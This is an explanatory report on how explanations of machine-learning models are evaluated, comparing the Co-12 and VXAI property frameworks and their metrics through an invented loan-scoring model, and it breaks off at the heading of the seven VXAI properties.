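# Judging explanations of AI models by separate properties: the frameworks, their metrics and whether the scores fit together

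## Why explanation quality was divided into properties

A machine-learning model turns an input, such as the details of a loan application, into an output, such as a score. A large neural network does this through millions of numerical steps, and nobody can follow its reasoning by reading the numbers. Researchers in explainable AI therefore build procedures that explain a model or one of its outputs. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) defines an explanation as a presentation of how a model reasons, functions or behaves, in terms that humans understand. The definition covers local explanations, which concern one output (why this applicant got this score), and global explanations, which concern the whole model.

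People want explanations mostly when they cannot fully specify what they require of a model. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) use the example of a "fair" classifier for loan approval. Fairness may be too abstract to encode completely, so a person has to examine the reasons behind the decisions. In their view, software that sorts letters by postal code needs no explanation, either because errors do little harm or because people already trust it after long use. A bad explanation can therefore do harm unnoticed, because the people who rely on explanations have no complete test of the model to fall back on.

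### A loan model and three explanations of it

An explanation method takes a model, and usually one of its outputs, and produces an explanation. These explanations differ a good deal from method to method. The loan model below was invented for this report to illustrate the differences. It has four yes/no features, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no: income (a), savings (b), credit history (c) and postcode (d).

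score = 0.2 + 0.6 × max(a, b) + 0.2 × c

The term max(a, b) equals 1 if an applicant has income, savings or both, so having both adds no more than having one. Postcode does not affect the score. The applicant in this example has all four features and scores 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.0. A test removes a feature by replacing its value with a baseline value, here 0.

A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its importance to one output. One well-known kind uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (2019) describes a Shapley value as a feature's contribution averaged over every possible ordering of the features. In this example, the calculation starts with every feature at 0, where the score is 0.2, and switches the features on one by one. Whichever of income and savings comes first raises the score by 0.6, and the other then adds nothing.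 Each comes first in half the orderings, so each gets 0.3. Credit history always adds 0.2 and postcode always adds 0. The four values sum to 0.8, the difference between the starting score of 0.2 and the final score of 1.0.

A cruder attribution method would take the complete application, remove one feature at a time and record the drop in the model's output. It gives income 0, savings 0, credit history 0.2 and postcode 0. Income and savings each get 0 because when one is removed, the other makes up for it. Both sets of numbers are calculated correctly for the same model and applicant, but a loan officer who saw only the second set would conclude that income does not matter.

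A rationale selects a set of important features without assigning them numbers. Income and credit history form one here, because removing the other two features leaves the score at 1.0. Savings and credit history form another. A counterfactual states a change to the input that would have changed the output. For instance, the applicant would have scored 0.4 with neither income nor savings.

### Three levels of testing

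In 2017, researchers had little agreement on how to judge explanations of AI models. Doshi-Velez and Kim found that some researchers showed a system was useful in some application and inferred that it must be interpretable. Others declared a class of models interpretable, such as linear models with few terms, and then looked for the best model within it. Both approaches relied on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this was a reasonable first test, since explanations are meant for humans, but it cannot settle comparisons. For example, a model that uses few features and a model that uses few prototypes (typical examples with which it compares new cases) are both sparse, but we cannot rank them by intuition.

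They proposed sorting evaluations into three levels. In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task with the explanations. For example, doctors use them to make diagnoses, or students use a homework-hint system and then take a test. The baseline is how much explanations written by people help others do the same task. Of the three levels, this one gives the strongest evidence and costs the most.

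Human-grounded evaluation replaces the experts with lay people and the job with a simpler task that keeps its essence. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, or they might see an explanation and an input and try to predict the model's output, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call forward simulation. Forward simulation can catch explanations that lead people to wrong predictions. In the loan example, suppose someone has the starting score of 0.2 and the Shapley values, and must predict the score of an applicant with savings and a good credit history but no income. Adding up gives 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.7, while the model's score is 1.0.

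Functionally grounded evaluation uses a computed proxy for explanation quality, such as the number of features in an explanation, instead of experiments with people. It is cheap and needs no ethics approval. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought it most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the kind of model being evaluated, though they also allowed it for immature methods and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical. They left the choice of proxies as an open problem. To make progress on it, they suggested building a large table of real tasks against explanation methods, with each cell recording how well the method served the task. Researchers could then extract the underlying factors from the table. They conceded that every cell would need an evaluation in a real application, which makes the table expensive to fill.

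The three levels classify a test by who or what carries it out and on which task, but not by which quality of the explanation it measures. Counting the features in an explanation and checking whether the explanation matches the model are both functionally grounded tests, yet they measure different qualities. Tests with people can also leave the quality unclear. If loan officers catch more errors with explanations than without, the explanations may have been true to the model, or short enough to read, or may merely have prompted the officers to look at each file twice. Doshi-Velez and Kim's advice to match the type of evaluation to the claim is sound, but a researcher who has settled on computed measures still has to choose among them.

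### Why a single verdict misleads

The smallest useful division has two parts. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) requires that explanations make sense to a human user and accurately reflect the model. Nauta and colleagues, who list twelve properties, use "coherence" for an explanation's agreement with what people already know or expect (many papers call this plausibility) and "correctness" for its accuracy about the model (also called faithfulness).

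Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, illustrate what happens when a reader confuses the quality of an explanation with the quality of the model. An image classifier labels a picture as a bird, and an explanation method produces a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marks the regions that supposedly decided the output. If the colours fall where a person would expect, the model may be sound and the heatmap faithful, or the model may be flawed and the heatmap wrong in a way that hides the flaw. If the colours fall somewhere odd, either a faithful heatmap has exposed a flawed model or an unfaithful heatmap has made a sound model look flawed. The reader can't tell these cases apart by looking at the heatmap. A mistake can reduce users' trust in a good model or strengthen their trust in a bad one, and Dembinsky and colleagues consider the second more critical.

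An attribution for the loan model that gave postcode 0.3 would look alarming, and it would be wrong, because the formula does not use postcode. If the bank added postcode to the formula, the same attribution might be right, and it would then be a mistake to call the explanation bad when the cause for alarm was the bank's model.

Researchers nonetheless often present only a few examples that look reasonable. Such examples can be misleading. Nauta and colleagues cite a demonstration by Adebayo and colleagues that heatmaps for image models can closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and has no connection with the model. A viewer sees the outline of the object and takes it for the model's reason. Showing the heatmaps to more people would not solve this problem. Critics quoted by Nauta and colleagues argue that user studies favour simple explanations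 close to what users expect, and so penalise methods that may reflect the network more closely. This is a fair objection to using such studies to test whether an explanation is correct, but it does not apply when they test whether people understand it.

### The lists before 2020

The habit of dividing explanation quality is older than the heatmap. In the 1990s many researchers worked on rule extraction, which turns a trained neural network into if-then rules. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, warned that without some capacity for explanation networks might never realise their full potential, and they offered a scheme for classifying the techniques. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*, set out its five dimensions:

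- the expressive power of the rules, meaning the form they take;
- translucency, or how far the method looks inside the network;
- portability to other networks and training procedures;
- the quality of the rules;
- the computational complexity of the method.

Researchers further divided rule quality into four criteria, and *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) gives the usual way to compute each. Fidelity, an older name for correctness, is the percentage of test examples that the rules classify as the network does. Accuracy is the percentage that they classify correctly. Consistency means that rules from different training sessions classify the test examples the same way. Researchers measure comprehensibility by counting the rules and the conditions in each rule, so in practice they measure compactness, or how small the explanation is.

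Zhou then showed that two entries on this list can pull against each other. Write f_R for the rules, f_N for the network and h for the true answer:

fidelity = 1 − P(f_R ≠ f_N)

accuracy = 1 − P(f_R ≠ h)

When the network gets a test case wrong, rules that reproduce the error lose accuracy, while rules that give the right answer lose fidelity. Rules with 100% fidelity can therefore be only as accurate as the network. Several research groups had found extracted rules that generalised better than the network they came from, and raising the fidelity of such rules to 100% must eventually reduce their accuracy.

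Zhou argued that researchers had confused two goals. Someone who wants a readable and accurate classifier, and uses the network as a tool for getting one, should drop fidelity from the criteria. Someone who wants to understand the network should drop accuracy, because rules that outperform the network cannot reveal how it works. The episode supports listing criteria separately, since a single score for rule quality would have hidden the conflict. It is also slight evidence against lists, because by Zhou's account the four criteria were the prevailing framework and nobody had recognised the conflict in the nine years since 1995.

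Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Marko Bohanec carried the approach over to explanations of any model in a 2018 book chapter, "Perturbation-based explanations of prediction models". *Properties of Explanations*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, goes through their list. Four properties belong to explanation methods, and they closely follow the 1995 dimensions: expressive power, translucency, portability and algorithmic complexity. Nine belong to individual explanations. Accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility return from the work on rules. The additions are:

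- stability, which is continuity in the standard vocabulary: similar inputs get similar explanations;
- certainty, whether the explanation reflects how sure the model is;
- degree of importance, whether it shows which of its parts matter most;
- novelty, whether it signals that the input lies far from the training data;
- representativeness, how many cases it covers.

Molnar remarks that for some of these nobody is clear how to measure them correctly, and he calls comprehensibility "the elephant in the room".

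Other lists appeared almost at once. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, proposed predictive accuracy, descriptive accuracy and relevancy to a human audience. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019) lists generalizability, fidelity and persuasibility, and adds robustness, capability and certainty. Some of the variety is only verbal, since descriptive accuracy and fidelity are both names for correctness, but some is substantive. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) objects that the dimensions of one of the earliest schemes for rule extraction overlap, because the quality of rules depends heavily on their expressive power. Such overlap can result in counting the same merit twice.

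The word "consistency" has the opposite problem, because it names several different properties. In the work on rules, it meant agreement between training sessions. In the 2018 list, it means that different models with similar predictions get similar explanations, and for Nauta and colleagues it means that identical inputs get identical explanations. Molnar doubts that the 2018 version is always desirable, and the loan model illustrates why. If one bank's formula replaced max(a, b) with income alone and another bank's replaced it with savings alone, the two models would give identical scores to applicants who have both or neither, yet truthful explanations of those scores should differ.

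### Property, operationalization and metric

Much of this confusion comes from failing to distinguish properties, operationalizations and metrics. A property is a named way in which an explanation can be good or bad. An operationalization translates the property's definition into something a computer can calculate. A metric is a particular calculation, with all its settings, that returns a score.

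In *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019) took their evaluation criteria mainly from the 1995 list and turned them into calculations. They trained networks so that small decision trees could imitate them. They measured a tree's complexity, and so its comprehensibility, by the average number of decision nodes an input passes on the way to a prediction, and they also inspected the trees by eye. Zhou's version of comprehensibility counts rules and conditions instead. The two measures can disagree, because a tree with hundreds of branches, most of which hardly any input reaches, has a short average path but a very long list of rules. For consistency, Schaaf and colleagues computed the probability that the trees from S training sessions all agree on a test example. On a fixed test set, that probability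 can only fall or stay level as S increases, so a consistency score means little without the value of S.

The test data matter just as much. If the bank approves every score above 0.5, the model approves twelve of the sixteen possible applicants, those with income or savings. Suppose the explanation is the rule "approve if the applicant has income", which approves only the eight with income. The rule and the model disagree about the four applicants who have savings but no income, so the rule's fidelity is 12/16, or 75%. When the rule is tested only on applicants with income, its fidelity is 100%. Dasgupta and colleagues note that their own measures of faithfulness also depend on the distribution of the test data. The longer rule "approve if the applicant has income or savings" reaches 100% on all sixteen, but it adds a condition, and no formula in the 1995 list sets how much extra fidelity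 justifies an added condition.

Naming properties separately has clearly helped in some cases. It clarifies the bird heatmap example, and it let Zhou distinguish two goals that others had treated as one. But each property can be operationalized in several ways, each with many possible metrics. Even faithfulness, which most lists include, has conflicting definitions. A list of a dozen properties can therefore produce scores that have no common scale and may disagree even when they are for the same property. For all the cases that follow, the question is whether such lists make clear what a test of an explanation establishes or break explanation quality into numbers that nobody can compare.

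## The Co-12 list: twelve properties and their tests

Nauta and colleagues call their list Co-12 because all twelve names begin with "Co". They took the properties from conceptual papers on what makes an explanation good, and grouped different words for the same idea. They tried to cover as many of the suggested properties as possible while keeping overlaps in meaning small.

Nauta and colleagues drew the tests from published papers. They searched the titles of papers at twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020 for words such as "explain" and "interpretable", and found 606 papers. After they removed workshop papers, tutorials and similar items, 494 remained, of which 361 introduced, applied or evaluated a method for explaining a machine-learning model. Of the 312 that introduced a new method, 33% supported it only with individual examples and 22% tested it on people.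 Because the properties came from theory and the tests from practice, the two would not necessarily match one to one.

### The three groups

Nauta and colleagues sort the properties by whether they mainly concern the content of an explanation, its presentation or its user.

| Group | Property | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | how truly the explanation reflects the model |
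| Content | Completeness | how much of the model's behaviour it covers |
| Content | Consistency | whether identical inputs get identical explanations |
| Content | Continuity | whether similar inputs get similar explanations |
| Content | Contrastivity | how well it distinguishes this output from others that might have occurred |
| Content | Covariate complexity | how hard its features, and the interactions between them, are to understand |
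| Presentation | Compactness | how small it is |
| Presentation | Composition | its format and organisation |
| Presentation | Confidence | whether it includes accurate information about certainty |
| User | Context | how relevant it is to the user's needs and expertise |
| User | Coherence | how well it agrees with what people already know or expect |
| User | Controllability | whether the user can correct it or interact with it |

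Several of these properties have few computed tests. Only two papers in the survey measured the quality of an explanation's confidence information, and only two measured controllability, by checking whether explanations improved after users gave feedback. To test context, some researchers assign a penalty to each change that a counterfactual recommends, which is infinite if an applicant would have to become younger. A typical test of covariate complexity checks whether a feature used in an explanation always matches the same recognisable thing, such as a bird's beak. To test composition, researchers judge how realistic generated images or texts are by comparing them with real ones. The other seven properties have better-developed tests.

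### Correctness

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced a test of correctness that does not require knowing the true explanation. They computed a heatmap for a trained image network, then replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. After each step they recomputed the heatmap and compared it with the original. Randomizing the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a heatmap that depends on that learning should change.

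The plain gradient, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would change the output, passed the test. So did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the plain gradient that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed. Its heatmap stayed much the same however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomized, so it cannot help anyone debug a model.

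Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline input to the real one. Whether it passed the test depended on how its heatmaps were compared. The comparison used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. When the signs of the values were ignored, the correlation stayed high, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero almost at once.

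Nauta and colleagues call sensitivity to the model's parameters a necessary but not sufficient condition for correctness. For example, in the loan model, an explanation method could read the coefficient 0.6 from the bank's formula and assign it to postcode. Randomizing the coefficient would change the explanation, so the method would pass the test even though postcode has no effect on the score.

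Failing a randomization test is also inconclusive. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that a method can fail for reasons other than insensitivity to the model's parameters, and cites evidence that the same method does well or badly depending on the model and the task. A correct explanation must depend on the model, but a given randomization metric may not detect that dependence.

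Controlled synthetic data allow a more direct comparison. The tester creates a dataset in which a known rule determines the answer, trains a model on it, confirms that the model is almost perfectly accurate, and then compares the explanation with the rule. One group in the survey generated images of flowers whose classes differed only in the colour of one part, and checked whether the explanations pointed to that part. A pass shows that the method recovered the intended reasoning, provided the model had learned it, which high accuracy doesn't guarantee. Suppose a tester generates artificial loan applicants and approves those with income, but the applicants with income are also the only ones with savings. A model that uses only savings will get every case right, and the test will mark a truthful explanation wrong because it names savings instead of income.

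Deletion tests use the original model and real inputs. In single deletion, the tester removes one feature at a time and correlates the change in output with the importance that the explanation gave the feature. For the applicant with all four features, the drops are 0 for income, 0 for savings, 0.2 for credit history and 0 for postcode. The Shapley values are 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0, and their Pearson correlation with the drops is 0. The cruder attribution consists of those same drops, so it gets a perfect correlation of 1, even though it would mislead a loan officer by giving income an importance of 0.

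In incremental deletion, the tester removes features one after another, most important first, without putting them back. The better the ordering, the sooner the output should fall. The Shapley values lead the tester to remove income, savings, credit history and then postcode. The score starts at 1.0 and is 1.0, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 after the four removals, an average of 0.45. (Swapping income and savings gives the same scores.) The cruder attribution puts credit history first and ties the other three features. If the tester breaks the ties at random, its average is 0.6, only slightly better than the 0.625 for a random order. So the Shapley values do better on incremental deletion and the cruder attribution does better on single deletion, although both are tests of correctness and differ only in whether the tester puts the features back.

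Both tests also depend on the baseline value. A loan applicant without savings is an ordinary case, but a photograph with a black square may be unlike anything in the training data. The output may then drop because the image is strange rather than because the square covered something important. Nauta and colleagues describe several remedies. Some researchers fill the gap with generated content or values from the original data. Others retrain the model on the altered inputs, but then they are testing a different model from the one they set out to explain.

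*Back to the Baseline* (2025) tested how much deletion scores depend on the baseline, which is whatever replaces the deleted pixels. It scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 images, using the same image network and changing only the baseline. The baselines were noise, a single value, local averages, shuffled pieces, and versions of the image that kept part of its frequency content. The ranking of the methods changed considerably with the baseline, so a claim that one method is "more correct" than another on a deletion test is incomplete without naming the baseline.

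### Completeness of reasoning and of output

Completeness has two parts on the Co-12 list. Reasoning-completeness is the extent to which an explanation describes the model's internal workings. The bank's formula, shown in full, describes them completely, while a set of rules trained only to copy the bank's decisions doesn't describe them at all. Researchers usually assess this part by argument, since it depends largely on the kind of explanation they choose.

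Output-completeness is the extent to which an explanation accounts for the model's output, and it has two simple tests. The preservation check keeps only the features that the explanation selects, and the model's decision should stay the same. The deletion check removes those features, and the decision should change.

The bank approves scores above 0.5. The rationale "income and credit history" passes the preservation check because the score stays at 1.0 when we keep only those two features. It fails the deletion check because, when we remove them, savings alone still brings the score to 0.8 and the bank still approves. The rationale "income and savings" passes both checks, with a score of 0.8 when we keep only those features and 0.4 when we remove them. Neither check detects a rationale that includes too many features. A rationale that lists all four passes both, even though postcode is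 irrelevant.

Nauta and colleagues also classify fidelity as a measure of output-completeness, although work on rule extraction uses it as the measure of correctness. They argue that fidelity compares only the outputs of the explanation and the model, so it doesn't guarantee that the explanation follows the model's reasoning. They cite a proof that for any classifier, one can construct another with the same outputs on all the data but arbitrarily manipulated heatmaps. The objection is sound, but their classification moves one of the oldest measures of correctness to another property, so readers who compare fidelity scores from different papers have to know how each paper uses the term. Dembinsky and colleagues later merged correctness and completeness into one property.

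### Consistency, continuity and contrastivity

Consistency depends partly on a method's design, since a method that involves no randomness always gives the same explanation of the same output from the same model. Nauta and colleagues also include a stronger requirement, implementation invariance, which says that two models that give the same outputs for all inputs should get the same explanations.

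Suppose a second bank writes the last term of the loan formula as 0.2 × c² instead of 0.2 × c. Because c is always 0 or 1, every possible applicant gets the same score from both banks. The Shapley values are also the same, since they depend only on the scores. But the gradient for an applicant with a good credit history is 0.2 at the first bank and 0.4 at the second. The gradient therefore violates implementation invariance, even though each number is correct for its formula.

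In practice, researchers often train the same network several times from different random starting weights and compare the explanations. This loosens the requirement, because the trained networks rarely agree on every input and may rely on different features even when they do. A low score may mean either that the explanation method is erratic or that it correctly reflects real differences between the networks.

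To test continuity, the tester changes an input slightly, checks that the model's output has hardly changed, and measures how similar the two explanations are. The output check is essential because an explanation should change if the decision does. Testers measure similarity in many ways, such as computing a rank correlation or counting the features that appear in the top ten of both explanations.

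A method that gives every input the same attribution passes a continuity test perfectly, while an accurate explanation can fail. If our applicant loses her savings but keeps her income, the model's score stays at 1.0, but the Shapley values for income and savings go from 0.3 and 0.3 to 0.6 and 0. A tester who counts one changed feature out of four as a slight variation would see a large jump in the explanation for an unchanged output. The jump is accurate, because income alone now contributes the 0.6 that the two features previously shared. Continuity is useful for catching explanations that change for no reason, but a tester needs evidence about correctness to know whether there was a reason.

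Contrastivity is based on the idea that an explanation should show why one thing happened instead of another. Nauta and colleagues take this idea from the computer scientist Tim Miller. One test computes a heatmap for the class "husky" and another for the class "wolf" on the same picture, then measures how much they differ. Identical heatmaps don't explain why the model chose one class over the other, though heatmaps that differ may still both be wrong.

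Nauta and colleagues also list the second test from Adebayo and colleagues under contrastivity. In this test, the researchers shuffle the labels of the training images, train a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of the false labels, and compare its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels. Plain gradients changed substantially, but the Guided Backpropagation heatmap for a handwritten digit still covered most of the digit, so a viewer could easily have mistaken it for a sensible explanation. Adebayo and colleagues presented this test and parameter randomization as a pair. In both, the researcher damages what the model has learned and checks whether the explanation changes, so it is not obvious that one measures contrastivity and the other correctness.

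### Compactness and coherence

Researchers test compactness by measuring an explanation's size, such as the number of features in a rationale. Some also measure redundancy, the overlap between parts of an explanation. A small explanation is quick to read but not necessarily true. For the loan model, the cruder attribution is more compact than the Shapley values because it has one non-zero number and they have three.

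To test coherence, researchers usually compare an explanation with what people have marked as relevant. For images, annotators draw a box or an outline around the object, and the tester divides the area where the heatmap and the marked region overlap by the total area they cover. A result of 1 means a perfect match. Nauta and colleagues show the limits of this test with a well-known example, a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A heatmap that highlights the snow correctly explains this bad classifier, but it scores low because it overlaps poorly with the outline of the animal.

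When there are no annotations, some researchers compare explanation methods with each other, using established methods as the standard. Nauta and colleagues also count this as a test of coherence, but warn that it does not test correctness.

### One test, several properties

Nauta and colleagues summarise the catalogue in a table that lists 29 tests against the twelve properties. A mark means that at least one paper in the survey used the test to evaluate that property. Nineteen tests are marked for only one property, and the other ten for two or three. Consistency, confidence and controllability have only one test each.

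Incremental deletion is marked as a test of correctness, output-completeness and compactness because researchers can measure all three from the same curve. For correctness, they compare the whole curve with the one produced by deleting features in random order. For output-completeness, they check whether removing every feature in the explanation changes the decision. For compactness, they count the removals needed to change the decision.

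With the Shapley values for our loan applicant, all three results look good. The average score after removal is 0.45, against 0.625 for a random order, the bank refuses the application once income, savings and credit history are gone, and two removals are enough for a refusal. Suppose instead that the tester uses each feature's most common value among the bank's applicants as its baseline, and that most applicants have savings but none of the other three features. "Removing" savings then means replacing 1 with 1. Removing the features in the same order gives scores of 1.0, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.8. Their average is 0.9, which is worse than the 0.875 for a random order, and the bank never refuses the application. The results for correctness, output-completeness and compactness all turn from good to bad, although neither the model nor the explanation has changed.

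A reader might take three good scores under three headings for three independent pieces of evidence. Even tests with different names can overlap. The deletion check has its own row in the table, but Nauta and colleagues note that it corresponds to a single point on the incremental deletion curve. They advise researchers to select several tests that together cover as many properties as possible. This is better than relying on one property, but an evaluator could do it with very few measurements. A profile would be more informative if it showed which scores came from the same calculation.

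### Two uses from 2026

Researchers who adopt Co-12 seldom use all twelve properties. *From Confusion to Clarity* (2025) evaluates prototype-based explanations on seven of them and adds two criteria of its own. It leaves out controllability, for example, because that property does not apply to prototype models. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) keeps correctness, coherence, continuity, contrastivity and compactness. It drops the other seven because they concern presentation or require information that the data and models lack.

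Two more studies show in detail what happens when researchers apply the list. *EXCODER* (Hahn, Königsfeld and colleagues, 2026) examines explanations of models that classify time series, such as heartbeats. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) examines explanations of a model's uncertainty.

| Property | Hahn and colleagues | Schiller and colleagues |
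|---|---|---|
| Correctness | incremental deletion, by the fall in classification performance | incremental deletion, by the change in uncertainty |
| Completeness | claimed, with no separate metric | omitted |
| Consistency | similarity across five retrained models | similarity across repeated runs on the same input |
| Continuity | claimed, with no separate metric | change in explanation relative to change in input |
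| Compactness | claimed, with no separate metric | how evenly importance is spread over the features |
| Coherence | agreement between explanation methods | omitted |
| Additions | similar subsequence accuracy, a new metric | conveyance, a new property |

Hahn and colleagues asked whether time series become easier to explain when a program first converts them into a short sequence of symbols, each standing for a pattern 25 time steps long. They trained classifiers on the symbols and on the raw series, using data from welding, machine tools and electrocardiograms, and applied up to five explanation methods to each.

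To test correctness, they removed the most important parts first and measured how much faster performance fell than under random removal. They measured performance by the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms. A different combination of classifier and explanation method did best on each dataset, and the best combination's advantage over random removal was 0.08 for machine tools, 0.21 for heartbeats and 0.25 for welding. The best results for heartbeats and welding came from raw series, so converting to symbols brought no general gain in correctness.

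To test consistency, Hahn and colleagues trained each classifier five times from different random starts and compared the explanations. LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one input, gave the most similar explanations. Those from the two gradient-based methods varied more. This may count in LIME's favour, or the gradients may reflect real differences between the five versions of each classifier.

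Hahn and colleagues measured coherence by the average similarity between the explanations that different methods gave of the same classifier. The calculation used no human knowledge, so the score has little to do with coherence as agreement with what people expect. They acknowledge that methods may disagree because they capture different aspects of a model, but also suggest that high agreement means the highlighted features are truly influential.

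Their own results give reason for doubt. For a simple linear classifier on the machine-tool data, the methods agreed at 0.84, but none of them beat random removal. Agreement was lower, at 0.71, for a small neural network on raw heartbeats, where all the methods clearly beat random removal, by 0.12 to 0.21. The linear classifier may also have predicted the same class every time. In the machine-tool data, 96% of the series belong to one class, and always predicting that class would give an F1 score of 0.49 averaged over the two classes. The linear classifier scored 0.49 under random removal. If it did always predict the majority class, no removal could have lowered its score, and the methods were agreeing about the features behind a decision that did not depend on the input.

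Hahn and colleagues added similar subsequence accuracy. They take the symbol that an explanation ranks highest, together with up to two symbols that follow it, and find every training series with the same symbols in the same position. The metric is the share of those series that belong to the same class as the example, averaged over the classes. LIME did best on all three datasets. Hahn and colleagues count the metric towards correctness and consistency, but it compares the highlighted pattern with the labels of the training data, and the classifier affects the score only through the explanation. The metric is therefore better evidence that a pattern is typical of a class than that the classifier used it. If a classifier relied on a pattern common to several classes, for example, a correct explanation would score badly.

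They also report "significantly more compact explanations". An explanation with one number per 25 time steps has fewer parts than one with a number per step, but they report no metric of size. A test of continuity would compare the explanations of slightly different inputs, and they report no metric for that either.

Schiller and colleagues used four of the twelve properties to judge uncertainty attributions, and measured each one separately. They left out the other eight because testing them needed users or a specific application, or because they raised conceptual problems. An uncertainty attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the model's uncertainty, so a doctor might learn which measurement makes a diagnosis doubtful. To compute one, they ran a network many times with random parts switched off, attributed each prediction to the input features, and took the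 variance of each feature's attribution across the runs.

The theory behind this procedure requires attribution methods that do not rely on random sampling. To check the metrics as well as the methods, Schiller and colleagues also included two methods that do, LIME and a sampled version of Shapley values. They reasoned that good metrics should score both worse than the others. On a dataset for predicting wine quality from 11 features, the metrics varied widely in whether they passed this check.

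To measure consistency, they repeated the calculation on the same input and compared the results in two ways, which gave very different scores for the sampled Shapley values. By Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the features, these values scored 0.005 with one of the two ways of switching off parts of the network, while the three suitable methods scored at least 0.96. By cosine similarity, which compares the directions of the two lists of numbers, the same Shapley values scored 0.964 and the suitable methods about 0.98.

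The compactness results suggest why. Schiller and colleagues measured compactness by entropy:

complexity = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is feature i's share of the total importance. The value is 0 if one feature has all the importance, and ln(11), about 2.40, if all 11 features have equal shares. The sampled Shapley values scored 2.38, so they were spread almost evenly. Two nearly even lists of positive numbers point in almost the same direction even when the order of the features is random. The high cosine similarity therefore reflected the evenness of the attributions, and told a reader nothing about whether the same features came out on top each time.

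To test continuity, Schiller and colleagues generated 50 slightly altered versions of each input and kept those for which the model was about equally uncertain. They then divided the relative change in the explanation by the relative change in the input and recorded the largest ratio, so lower scores are better. Sampled Shapley values scored best, at 4.5, even though their ranking of features was close to random from one run to the next. The suitable methods scored 24 to 26, and LIME scored 510. Schiller and colleagues found that a few extreme cases dominated the averages and concluded that the mean is a poor summary of this metric.

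On the correctness metric, where lower is better, the two unsuitable methods scored only slightly worse (1.21 to 1.22) than the others (about 1.12). Deletion also has a weakness here, because replacing a feature to remove a source of uncertainty can push the input outside the range of the training data and make the model more uncertain.

Conveyance, the property they added, is the reliability with which uncertainty shows up in the attribution. They measured it in two ways. Relative rank improvement starts with a deliberate disturbance, such as setting one feature of a wine far above its usual range. The disturbed feature should then move up the ranking of sources of uncertainty:

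improvement = (rank before − rank after) / rank before

A move from fourth place to first gives 0.75. The other metric, uncertainty conveyance similarity, compares the attribution with a mathematical approximation of how randomness inside the network should spread to the features.

Across individual wines, the two metrics were almost uncorrelated for every attribution method, with correlations between about −0.11 and 0.09. Schiller and colleagues conclude that the metrics capture complementary aspects of conveyance. They may, but we would also expect a correlation near zero if the metrics measured two different properties, or if one of them were mostly noise. The metrics agreed more when averaged over many wines, where both placed the two unsuitable methods below the three suitable ones. This agreement disappeared on images of handwritten digits. Relative rank improvement was negative there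 for every method, meaning that the disturbed parts of the image tended to move down the ranking, and the order in which this metric placed the methods changed almost at random from one image to the next.

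## The VXAI framework: seven properties from 362 publications

The second general list of properties, VXAI (short for the evaluation of explainable AI), is based on a wider literature search than the first. Dembinsky and colleagues at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) posted a preprint in June 2025, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the final version in January 2026.

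Dembinsky and colleagues looked for papers that proposed new metrics, or new variants of metrics, that need no human participants. Such papers are hard to find by keyword because researchers usually introduce a metric inside a paper about a new explanation method, and they have no common vocabulary for it. Dembinsky and colleagues therefore used database searches mainly to find surveys, then followed the references. Of the 362 papers they kept, 317 came from references and only six came directly from the databases.

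The papers contained more than 400 metrics. Dembinsky and colleagues combined those that worked in a similar way and measured the same thing, which left 41 groups. The largest group draws on 119 papers, half of the groups draw on five or fewer, and eight draw on only one.

### Three ways of sorting a metric

Dembinsky and colleagues sort each group by the property it measures, the type of explanation it suits, and what they call contextuality. The five types of explanation are feature attributions, concept-based explanations, examples (including counterfactuals), simple models that imitate the original, and explanations in ordinary language.

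Contextuality is the degree to which a metric depends on the model and the data, or interferes with them. It has five levels, and the loan model can illustrate each.

1. The tester looks only at the explanation and the input. Counting the non-zero numbers among the applicant's Shapley values gives three, and the tester doesn't need the bank's model to do it.
2. The tester also observes the model. Comparing the rule "approve if the applicant has income" with the bank's decisions requires those decisions but changes nothing.
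3. The tester changes the input, for instance by removing income and asking for a new score.
4. The tester changes the model, for instance by randomizing the coefficients or retraining.
5. The tester sets up a case with a known answer. The loan formula is simple enough to read, so an attribution that gives postcode 0.3 is plainly wrong.

The first two levels have 13 groups each, and the others have seven, six and two. Metrics at the first three levels can be used to judge the explanation that a particular applicant received. Metrics at the last two show how an explanation method behaves under conditions the tester has arranged. If two papers report good correctness scores, one from level 3 and one from level 4, only the first score would help an applicant who disputes her explanation. This scale, which has no equivalent in Co-12, is probably the most useful thing VXAI adds, because it records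 what a score is evidence about.

### The seven properties

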